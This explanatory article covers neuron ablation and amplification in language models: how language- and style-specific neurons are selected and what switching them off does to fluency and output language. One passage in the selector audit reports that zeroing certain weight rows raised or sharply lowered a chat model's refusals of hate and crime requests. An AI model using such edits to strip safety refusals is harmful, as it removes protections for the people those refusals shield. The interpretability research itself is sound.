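# Switching individual neurons off or up to steer what a language model writes: causal evidence and the cost in fluency

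## What is a neuron in a language model, and how is it switched off or turned up?

A large language model computes many intermediate numbers for every word it processes, and researchers can overwrite those numbers while the model runs. Some of these numbers are the activations of single neurons. Certain neurons have high activations in French text and near-zero activations elsewhere, while others respond to a style of writing. Holding the French-responsive neurons at zero tends to make the model's French worse or switch its output to another language. Raising their activations can make the model write French where it would have written English. Researchers use these interventions to find which parts of a model produce a given language or style, and to steer output without retraining. The altered text often reads worse than the original, so it can be hard to tell whether an intervention had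 a precise effect or simply damaged the model's writing.

### From tokens to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text it gives every token $w$ in its vocabulary a score $s_w$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

To generate text, a program picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. An intervention that changes one token therefore changes the input for every later token.

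Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of their layout that most later work on neurons follows. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a feed-forward block. A final step, the unembedding, converts the vector into scores for the next token. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, while the feed-forward block works on each token separately.

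Neither part replaces the vector. Each takes its input from the vector and adds its result back, so that the vector is a running sum, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the sum for layer $l$ as

$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{feed-forward}^{(l)}$$

Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Altering a neuron in layer 3 can therefore affect the scores directly, through what the neuron adds to the stream, and indirectly, by changing the input to every later layer.

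### The feed-forward block and its neurons

The original transformer used a plain feed-forward block: two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Leaving out constant terms, as Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, does, the formula is

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual stream vector as it enters the block. $W_1$ expands $x$ into a hidden layer that is typically four times as long. The function $f$ then acts on each hidden coordinate separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. The simplest choice of $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

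The same formula can be written as a sum over the hidden coordinates:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$$

A neuron is one term of this sum. Its input weights $k_i$ determine what it responds to, its activation $a_i$ is a single number computed for each token, and its output vector $v_i$ is fixed once training ends. The neuron contributes to the model only by adding $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave an influential description of the input weights as keys that match patterns in the text and the output vectors as stored values. In this description, the block returns a weighted sum of the values, with hundreds of them active at a time.

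Most recent models use a gated block instead. Shazeer tested several versions and found that they predicted text slightly better than the plain form; he offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The version named SwiGLU went into PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. It has three matrices:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_g)\otimes xW_u\big)\,W_2$$

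The sign $\otimes$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The sum over neurons survives the change, a point that Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, rely on. Only the activation has a new recipe, a product of two factors:

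$$a_i = \text{Swish}(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)$$

A neuron's activation is zero or positive in a ReLU block, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that it can be strongly negative in the gated blocks of modern models. The neuron then subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. "Turning up" such a neuron is ambiguous, because doubling a negative activation makes it more negative, while adding a positive number raises it.

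The hidden layer differs from the residual stream because $f$ acts on each hidden coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, and all the matrices that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the choice of its individual coordinates is arbitrary. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that would account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, they needed about a hundred times fewer hidden coordinates than coordinates of the block's output.

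Papers define "neuron" differently, though, so their counts differ. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which are its hidden coordinates. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, count 1,359,872 in the same model. That is 42,496 per layer, which matches the total number of output coordinates of every matrix in the layer, including attention. So "less than 1% of the neurons" refers to different sets of components in the two papers. Definitions of an active neuron also differ. Tang and colleagues call a neuron activated when the first factor of the gated product exceeds zero, whatever the sign of the second.

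### A two-token example

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out how a single neuron affects the next-token probabilities. If $e_w$ is the vector that the unembedding uses to score token $w$, then adding $a_i v_i$ to the stream changes the score of $w$ by $a_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$. The dot product $e_w\cdot v_i$ is a fixed measure of how much the neuron promotes or suppresses that token, and the activation $a_i$ scales the effect.

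A simple example has a vocabulary of two tokens, "le" and "the". Without the neuron, "le" scores 0.5 and "the" scores 1.5. Each unit of activation adds 0.8 to the score for "le" and subtracts 0.2 from the score for "the". If the text so far is French and the neuron's activation is 2, the scores become 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 and 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and softmax gives "le" a probability of about 0.73. Holding the activation at zero returns the scores to 0.5 and 1.5, and the probability of "le" drops to about 0.27. Raising the activation to 4 changes the scores to 3.7 and 0.7, and the probability of "le" rises to about 0.95.

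The probability of "le" depends only on the gap between the scores, which here is the activation minus 1. The same increase in activation can raise that probability by different amounts. Going from 0 to 1 raises it from 0.27 to 0.50, while going from 4 to 5 raises it from 0.95 to 0.98.

The arithmetic is exact only for a neuron in the last layer, because a neuron in an earlier layer also changes what later layers compute. Even in the last layer, it is exact only if one ignores the rescaling (layer normalisation) that models apply to the stream. Still, the fixed pushes are often intelligible. Geva and colleagues took a sample of output vectors and showed graduate students the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most. In GPT-2 the students could assign 37% of those tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector promoted "which", "whose" and "whom", and another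 promoted words for drinks and fast food.

### The interventions

Each intervention replaces the activation $a$ with another number $a'$ at every token, while the rest of the model runs as usual. The table shows their effect on a neuron whose activations on three successive tokens are 0, 1 and 3. The neuron's average activation is 0.5 over mixed text, and its typical activation in French is 2.

| Intervention | Formula | 0, 1, 3 become | Variation from token to token |
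|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | $a'=0$ | 0, 0, 0 | lost |
| Set to an average | $a'=\text{mean of } a$ over a corpus | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | lost, but the usual level remains |
| Set to the target's typical value | $a'=\text{mean or median of } a$ over target text | 2, 2, 2 | lost, at a level normal for the target |
| Multiply | $a'=\alpha a$, here $\alpha=2$ | 0, 2, 6 | kept and stretched; zeros stay zero |
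| Add | $a'=a+b$, here $b=2$ | 2, 3, 5 | kept, with the same differences |

Researchers usually switch a neuron off by setting it to zero. But zero is not a neutral value, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that the results can be noisy. Zero is also sometimes too weak. In one experiment in *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues had to hold neurons at −1 in Llama 3.1 and at −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo to get the effect they wanted.

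In the first three rows, the new value no longer depends on the text. Li and Janson (2024) call this total ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, and they include two more methods under the term. Resampling gives the neuron a value it took on some unrelated input, so the value varies but carries no information about the present text. In their own method, they search for the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

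Setting a neuron to its average activation can turn it down or up, depending on the text used to compute the average. An average over mixed text deactivates a French-responsive neuron in a French passage, lowering its activation from around 2 to 0.5. The same neuron is amplified in an English passage if the average comes from French text. The usual methods for turning a language up use text in that language. Kojima and colleagues fix each neuron at its median over such text, and Tang and colleagues raise it to its average. Both methods set the neuron to a level that occurs naturally, but a neuron that used to distinguish one French word from the next now has the same activation for all of them.

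Multiplying a neuron's activation by a fixed factor keeps the pattern of its activity across the text. Arora and colleagues scale groups of neurons by factors between −4 and 4, where 0 is the same as setting the activation to zero, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative factor reverses the neuron's effect. Multiplication does nothing to a neuron whose activation is zero and has little effect on one close to zero, as a French-responsive neuron may well be in an English passage.

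Adding avoids this problem. Gurgurov and colleagues add each neuron's average activation for the target language to its current value, and they argue that this is less destructive than replacement because it preserves the contextual signal. Adding $b_i$ to neuron $i$ puts the same vector, $b_i v_i$, into the residual stream at every token, on top of the neuron's usual varying contribution. That variation may no longer make a difference, though, since the example above shows that one unit of activation has little effect once the push is already strong.

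### Why intervene at all?

A neuron that is active in French text may play no part in producing French. It may respond to something that other components put into the stream, while its own output vector makes no difference to the next word. In the two-token example, a second neuron could also have an activation of 2 in French text, but its pushes on "le" and "the" would both be zero. Recording the activations would not distinguish the two neurons, but setting each to zero in turn would. The probability of "le" drops to 0.27 when the first neuron is set to zero and does not change when the second is.

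The intervention can test causation because the experimenter, rather than the text, sets the neuron's activation. A common cause therefore cannot explain why the activation and the output change together. Language models are unusually convenient for such experiments because one can run the same prompt twice and change only the chosen neuron.

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons that seemed to matter and sorted them into six groups, using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would predict. Scaling the "state" group did not change the model's top answer, although its descriptions fitted the task just as well. It may have caused smaller shifts in probability, but one would have expected a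 larger effect from the label alone.

A set of neurons is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when they are disabled, and *sufficient* if putting them into the right state produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how to test each claim by patching, which means copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run tests necessity, and copying normal activations into the altered run tests sufficiency. For language neurons, the corresponding test of necessity is to deactivate neurons that respond to French while the model is writing French, and the corresponding test of sufficiency is to amplify them while it is writing English.

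Neither result implies the other. Suppose the two-token model has two identical neurons, each with the pushes described above, so that the gap between the scores is their combined activation minus 1. When both activations are 2, "le" has a probability of 0.95. Switching off either neuron lowers this only to 0.73, so neither is necessary for "le" to be the more likely token. Yet each is sufficient, because raising either one to 2 when both start at zero takes "le" from 0.27 to 0.73. When both activations are 0.75, each neuron is necessary and neither is sufficient alone, because "le" has a probability of 0.62 with both and 0.44 with only one.

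Real models do contain redundancy of the first kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when researchers disable the ones that normally do a job, and cite an estimate that the backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same pattern for an idealised model: with enough redundancy, a component can be sufficient to flip a decision even though removing any single component does not change it. If switching off one neuron has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron does nothing.

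Both words also depend on context. Patching results hold for the prompts tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, and "sufficient" always means sufficient with the rest of the model intact. If French appears only when a neuron is amplified far above any value it reaches in ordinary text, the experiment shows what the neuron's output vector can do, but not that the model normally produces French that way.

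### Neurons with several functions

A polysemantic neuron serves several unrelated functions. If a neuron that responds to French also helped to close quotation marks in English, holding it at zero would harm both functions. The harm to English punctuation would be collateral damage, meaning a change outside the trait that the experimenter meant to alter. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect a similar overlap in their own results, where turning up the neurons associated with nearly any language improved performance in Hindi and Urdu.

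Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. In Gerstner and Schütze's summary, one view is that the meaningful units in a model are overlapping directions spread over many neurons, so a single neuron seldom means one thing. A middle position is that the units are small combinations of neurons, sometimes just one neuron. Recent evidence suggests that single neurons are more useful units than the first view implies. Arora and colleagues could reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement almost completely with about 200 neurons, and Ye and colleagues found neurons roughly as interpretable as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into cleaner parts. But a neuron that helps explain one task can also affect others, and the methods that select neurons for an intervention usually check only for the target trait.

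### Three measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Lower perplexity is better. If the next word in the two-token example is "le", perplexity on that token is 1.4 with the neuron at 2 and 3.7 with the neuron at zero.

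BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with one or more reference texts, and penalizes output that is too short. A good translation can therefore score badly if it uses different words than the references.

Automatic language identification uses a classifier to judge which language a text is in. Kojima and colleagues use the classifier FastText and count a text as French, for example, if its score for French exceeds 0.5. The score reflects only the language, so a text can pass without making sense.

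## How are the neurons to be changed chosen?

Even the smallest Llama 2 has about 352,000 neurons, too many to switch off one at a time while measuring the effect in several languages. Researchers instead give every neuron a score that is quick to compute, then change the neurons at the extreme end of the ranking. A rule or score used to choose neurons is called a selector. Some selectors use only the neurons' activations while the model reads sample texts. Others also estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output.

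### Language activation probability entropy

The usual selector for languages is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. They fed each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and counted how often each neuron fired, meaning that its activation was above zero. Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron fires. Dividing each share by the sum of the shares gives numbers that add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of those numbers:

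$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \text{LAPE}=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$$

Entropy measures how evenly the firing is spread over the languages. It is zero for a neuron that fires in one language only. For a neuron that fires equally often in all of them it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here are four invented neurons and three languages:

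| Neuron | Firing rate in French, Spanish, Chinese | After division by the sum | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.006, 0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.60, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.83 |

Neuron A is a good candidate for a French neuron, but neuron B is not, because its entropy is almost at the maximum for three languages (ln 3, or about 1.10). Neuron C has the same entropy as A but fires on only six French tokens in a thousand, so entropy alone is not enough. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep those whose firing rate exceeds a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Neuron A passes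 this test, but C does not. A neuron is assigned to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold, so D would count as both French and Spanish if its entropy were low enough.

In that model, the selection procedure yielded about 23,000 neurons. English had only 836 of them, while each of the six other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suspected that English needs few neurons of its own because it dominates the training data. Later work suggests that the procedure may be part of the reason.

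LAPE scores depend on which languages are in the sample. A neuron that fires for French and Italian looks specific to French if the sample has no Italian text. The score also ignores the size of an activation, since 0.01 and 5 both count as firing. Tang and colleagues tried using average activations instead of firing rates, but this did not help. Switching off the Indonesian neurons chosen this way also damaged Spanish.

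### Ranking by average precision

Kojima and colleagues measured how well each neuron works as a crude language detector. They ran the model on 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's value over the tokens in each text, which gave one number per neuron per text. To look for French neurons, they sorted the 3,000 texts by a neuron's number and computed its average precision. To do this, they went down the list, noted at each French text what share of the texts so far were French, and then averaged those shares.

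Suppose there are six texts, two of them French. If the French texts rank first and third, the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If they rank fifth and sixth, it is (1/5 + 2/6)/2, or 0.27. With 500 French texts among 3,000, a perfect detector scores 1, and a neuron unrelated to French scores around 0.17. A neuron that has its lowest values on French text scores about 0.09.

That last neuron can be used to identify French as reliably as the first, but with the sign reversed. Kojima and colleagues therefore select the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, whereas the earlier method they adapted used only the highest. To test whether the bottom neurons matter, they fixed the selected neurons at their typical values for a language and had the model write without a prompt. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, 6% of the texts were in Chinese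 before the intervention. Fixing the top 1,000 Chinese neurons lowered this to 1%, while fixing the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. Averaged over six languages, the target language appeared in 55% of texts with the top neurons, 60% with the bottom ones and 93% with both. The combined set is twice as large, which may partly explain its higher rate, but the Chinese result compares sets of equal size.

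### Subtracting one list from another

For styles, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, use a simpler procedure. They feed the model texts in two styles, such as formal and informal. For each style they keep the neurons with positive activations, sort them by activation, and take the top $k$. Then they delete every neuron that is on both lists:

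$$N_{\text{formal}} = S_{\text{formal}}\setminus S_{\text{informal}},\qquad N_{\text{informal}} = S_{\text{informal}}\setminus S_{\text{formal}}$$

They tried values of $k$ from 500 to 10,000 and kept the one that worked best on validation data. They use the subtraction because LAPE, when applied to styles, produced lists that overlapped heavily.

A hard cut-off can keep a neuron that hardly distinguishes formal from informal text and drop one that distinguishes them better. With $k$ = 1,000, a neuron ranked 990th for formal text and 1,010th for informal text counts as a formal neuron. A neuron ranked 1st for formal text and 900th for informal text drops out because it is in the top 1,000 for both.

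### Where the selected neurons lie

In the models studied in 2024, language neurons cluster at both ends of the network. Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Kojima and colleagues found the same pattern in XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 with a different selection method. Both groups give similar explanations, in which the first layers convert each language into a shared representation, the middle layers work on meaning, and the last layers convert the result back into the words of a particular language. Tang and colleagues also found that the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text were most alike in the middle layers, where language neurons are rare, which fits this explanation.

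Language neurons are distributed differently in newer models. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B in 21 languages and found most of the language neurons in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks in the first half of the network. Mistral-Nemo and two Aya Expanse models, which their developers built to be multilingual, showed the same concentration in later layers. The selection method cannot fully explain the difference, since Tang and colleagues also used LAPE. The models, sample texts and set of languages also differed between the studies, so the cause remains unknown. The style neurons that Lai and colleagues found in Llama 3 are also mostly in the last few layers.

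The choice of languages also affects how much the neurons for different languages appear to overlap. Kojima and colleagues reported an overlap of less than 5% between any two of their six languages in one model. Gurgurov and colleagues included closely related languages, and about three quarters of the Swedish neurons in Llama 3.1 were also Danish neurons.

### From selective neurons to effective ones

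LAPE, average precision and list subtraction use only a neuron's activations, so they cannot distinguish between the two neurons in the two-token example. These neurons are equally active in French text, but only the first affects the next word.

Attribution scores bring in the effect on the output. One first picks a number $m$ that captures the behaviour, such as the score of "le" minus the score of "the". The simplest attribution score for a neuron multiplies two things: the difference between its activation on the text of interest and on some comparison text, and the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ changes when the activation changes slightly:

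$$\text{attribution} = (a - a_{\text{comparison}})\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

In the two-token example, each unit of the first neuron's activation widens that gap by 1. If its activation is 2 in French and 0 in English, its attribution is 2. The second neuron has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is zero. One backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, so attribution takes much less computation than switching off each neuron in turn.

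The gradient is only accurate for small changes, though. Suppose $m$ is the probability of "le" and the activation is 4. The probability is already 0.95 and barely responds to a further nudge, so the formula gives an attribution of 0.18. Setting the neuron to zero would in fact lower the probability by 0.68. Researchers have several remedies:

- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient over a series of steps between the comparison activation and the actual one. In this example it recovers the full 0.68.
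- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and divides it among the components of each layer in turn, working backwards and keeping the total constant.
- **RelP** replaces each nonlinear function with a linear one that gives the same result on the text in question, and takes gradients through this simplified model.

Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP found smaller sets of neurons that reproduced the model's behaviour equally well, and it needed one backward pass instead of ten.

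Attribution only estimates a neuron's effect, and *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) reports cases in which ranking neurons by local gradient missed the ones that control a behaviour. The estimate also depends on whether the gradient may pass through later feed-forward blocks. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), allowing this can credit two neurons for the same effect, while blocking it undervalues neurons that work through those blocks. That study therefore uses RelP only to assemble a broad pool of candidates, then tests them by intervention.

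### Selected neurons that matter less than random ones

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested whether language neurons are important for understanding a language. Their own selector uses layer-wise relevance propagation to look for neurons whose relevance is concentrated in very large values on a few texts in the target language, but not on texts in other languages. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they set the neurons chosen by each selector to zero and compared the results with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives percent accuracy on a multiple-choice test in the language whose neurons they switched off.

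| Language and test | No intervention | LAPE | Random | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (MMLU) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 34.8 |
| Chinese (C-Eval) | 34.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| Vietnamese (Belebele) | 37.2 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 |

Switching off LAPE's neurons did less harm to multiple-choice accuracy than switching off random ones in all three languages, and Vietnamese accuracy rose slightly. This may be because a random set includes neurons that are active in every language, which LAPE is designed to exclude. LAPE's neurons still have an effect, since Tang and colleagues found that disabling them makes text in the target language harder for the model to predict, which is a different skill from answering multiple-choice questions.

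CRANE's neurons clearly matter more in English and Vietnamese, but they are not very specific. Switching off the English set also cut Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 28.1%, and in Chinese the selector did worse than choosing neurons at random. The Vietnamese figure of 22.3% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had lost whatever ability the test measures.

### An audit of seven selectors

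Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Faithfulness to Refusal* by zeroing rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one number of a matrix's output. Zeroing a row in either input matrix of a gated feed-forward block holds one neuron at zero. The comparison also covered rows of the output matrix and of attention, so its "neurons" include more than the hidden coordinates.

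Seven selectors ranked all the rows in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Three used attribution: layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and a consensus that combines the two rankings. The others were average activation, the size of the weights, Wanda (which multiplies the weights by the typical size of their inputs) and random choice. Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows that a selector ranked *lowest* and measured perplexity on English text. If the ranking is right, the model should survive. Zeroing the top 30% should ruin it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

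| Selector | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Average activation and Wanda each produced almost the same ranking whichever sample of texts was used, but the rows they ranked as least important turned out to be essential. This result is a good reason not to trust a selection method just because it picks the same neurons every time.

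Attribution's advantage can come from the rows it selects within each layer or simply from sparing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows while keeping the number that each method took from each layer. For integrated gradients, this raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so the particular rows mattered. For relevance propagation, it improved perplexity from 830 to 459, so on this measure the method's advantage in Llama 3.1 8B came from its choice of layers.

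Removing 30% of a model's rows is also a far larger intervention than changing the 1% or less that is usual for language neurons, and a row that matters to the model in general may not matter for one trait. In a second test, closer to steering, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make a chat model refuse harmful requests, by comparing attributions on matched harmful and harmless prompts. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows selected by attribution raised refusals to between 82% and 95% for requests involving hate or crime. Zeroing rows with high average activation lowered refusals instead, from 49% to 12% for hate requests.

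Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both found sets of rows that worked, but the sets had only 3% to 6% of their rows in common. Neither method was best in every model. A successful intervention therefore does not show that the chosen neurons are the only set that would work for a trait.

### Comparing whole distributions

Experiments by Kojima and colleagues suggested that a neuron can mark a language by having low values. LAPE is poorly suited to finding such neurons. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on 5% of tokens in English and 60% in each of the others has a LAPE of 1.84, close to the maximum of 1.95, even though it separates English from the other six.

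*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), published in September, proposes a selector that uses the full range of activations, including negative ones. For each neuron it builds a histogram of activations per language and measures the area that each pair of histograms shares:

$$S_{k,k'}=\int \min\big(p_k(a),\,p_{k'}(a)\big)\,da$$

Here $p_k(a)$ is the density of activation $a$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no activation values. The selector then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible, and keeps the neuron if that overlap is below a threshold, about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller group determines the neuron's label, which is single-language if the group contains one language and multi-language if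 it contains more, such as Chinese and Japanese.

In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE found 61 English neurons, while the new selector found 188, 70% of which had a negative average activation on English text. The new selector found 199 neurons for Vietnamese, so English was no longer an outlier. LAPE probably found so few English neurons partly because it counts only positive activations.

The new selector's advantage over LAPE depends on how the neurons are switched off. The study usually replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. This increased the model's surprise in the target language by an average of 1.20 nats per token for the new selector's single-language neurons and 0.57 for LAPE's. When the study set the neurons to zero instead, the averages were 0.37 and 0.41. The new selector then did slightly less damage in total, but still more per neuron, because it used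 about a third fewer neurons. It lost its lead because zeroing has little effect on neurons whose activations are already near zero. Its English neurons are near zero on English text, so zeroing them added only 0.01 nats, while setting them to their average in other languages added 1.47.

In the study's steering test, the experimenters suppressed the neurons of the source language, raised those of the target language to their usual level, and used a classifier to check which language the model wrote in. They set the source-language neurons chosen by LAPE to zero, but set those chosen by the new selector to their average over other languages. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the intended language.

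| Direction | Model | LAPE | New selector, single-language neurons | New selector, with multi-language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages to English | SmolLM3 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Other languages to Chinese | SmolLM3 3B | 51 | 20 | 95 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 14 | 76 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| English to other languages | SmolLM3 3B | 0 | 26 | 60 |
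| | Llama 3.1 8B | under 1 | 59 | 87 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 37 | 68 | 95 |

Steering into English works with any of the neuron sets, probably because these models tend towards English anyway. For Chinese, the new selector's single-language neurons do worse than LAPE's. It finds only 27 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, because it assigns 93% of its Chinese neurons to groups shared with other languages, mainly Japanese. With those shared neurons added, the new selector does better than LAPE.

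The gap is largest when the model has to switch from English to another language. A different patching rule would probably not have helped LAPE there, since its 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had almost no effect on English under either rule. But the new selector's English neurons also had almost no effect when set to zero, so it might well have lost much of its lead under LAPE's rule. Its success in moving a model out of English depends on both the neurons it chooses and the patching rule.

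## What happens when a language's neurons are switched off?

LAPE selects neurons by how they respond to text, without checking what they do. Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by switching them off, one language at a time. They used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and BLOOM with 7.1 billion, and repeated the test on OPT, Mistral, Phi-2 and the chat version of Llama 2. The selected neurons made up 1% of each model's neurons, shared among up to seven languages, so each run set only a small fraction of a percent to zero. In the largest Llama 2, the 5,153 Chinese neurons are about 0.2% of the total.

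### Predicting text

Tang and colleagues first measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all more recent than the models' training data. They arranged the changes in perplexity in a grid, with a row for each set of neurons they switched off and a column for each language they tested. If the neurons are specific to their languages, the large increases should lie on the diagonal, where the neurons' language is also the one tested. When they chose the neurons with LAPE, the large increases mostly lay there in every model. They didn't find this pattern when they chose neurons at random, when they chose neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens, or when they chose by comparing how much training on each language changed each weight.

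The exceptions were mostly pairs of languages with something in common. Switching off Chinese neurons also raised perplexity in Japanese, and vice versa, probably because the two languages shared about a quarter of their neurons. When the experimenters enlarged the set of French neurons in steps, up to a selection ratio of 10%, Spanish was the only other language much affected.

*Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) also reports that switching off a language's neurons harms that language most. It chooses neurons by a simpler method, keeping those whose activation in one language is more than two standard deviations above average. According to *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), the damage to a language grows when neurons it shares with some other languages are switched off too.

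In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that matter most for Chinese seem to be ones it shares with Japanese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested this by setting neurons to their average activation in other languages. For the neurons that its selector assigned to Chinese alone, this added only 0.01 nats of surprise per token of Chinese, compared with 0.33 for the Chinese neurons chosen by LAPE, another selection method. For the 232 neurons that the paper's selector assigned to both Chinese and Japanese, it added 1.24 nats in Chinese, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.5, and 0.92 in Japanese. So if switching off the neurons assigned to one language alone has little effect, that may only be because the important neurons also serve a second language.

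### Writing answers

To test writing, Tang and colleagues translated a set of open-ended questions into six languages other than English, leaving out questions on mathematics and programming. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered them, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Bold type marks the scores in the language whose neurons were switched off.

| Neurons switched off | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
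|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| French | **2.50** | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | **2.01** | 3.51 | 2.56 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | **2.46** | 2.31 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | **1.84** | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Vietnamese | 3.19 | 2.49 | 3.93 | 2.74 | **2.74** | 3.59 |
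| Indonesian | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.21 | **2.84** |

Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Each language scored lowest when its own neurons were off. Switching off random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.26, sometimes upwards, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

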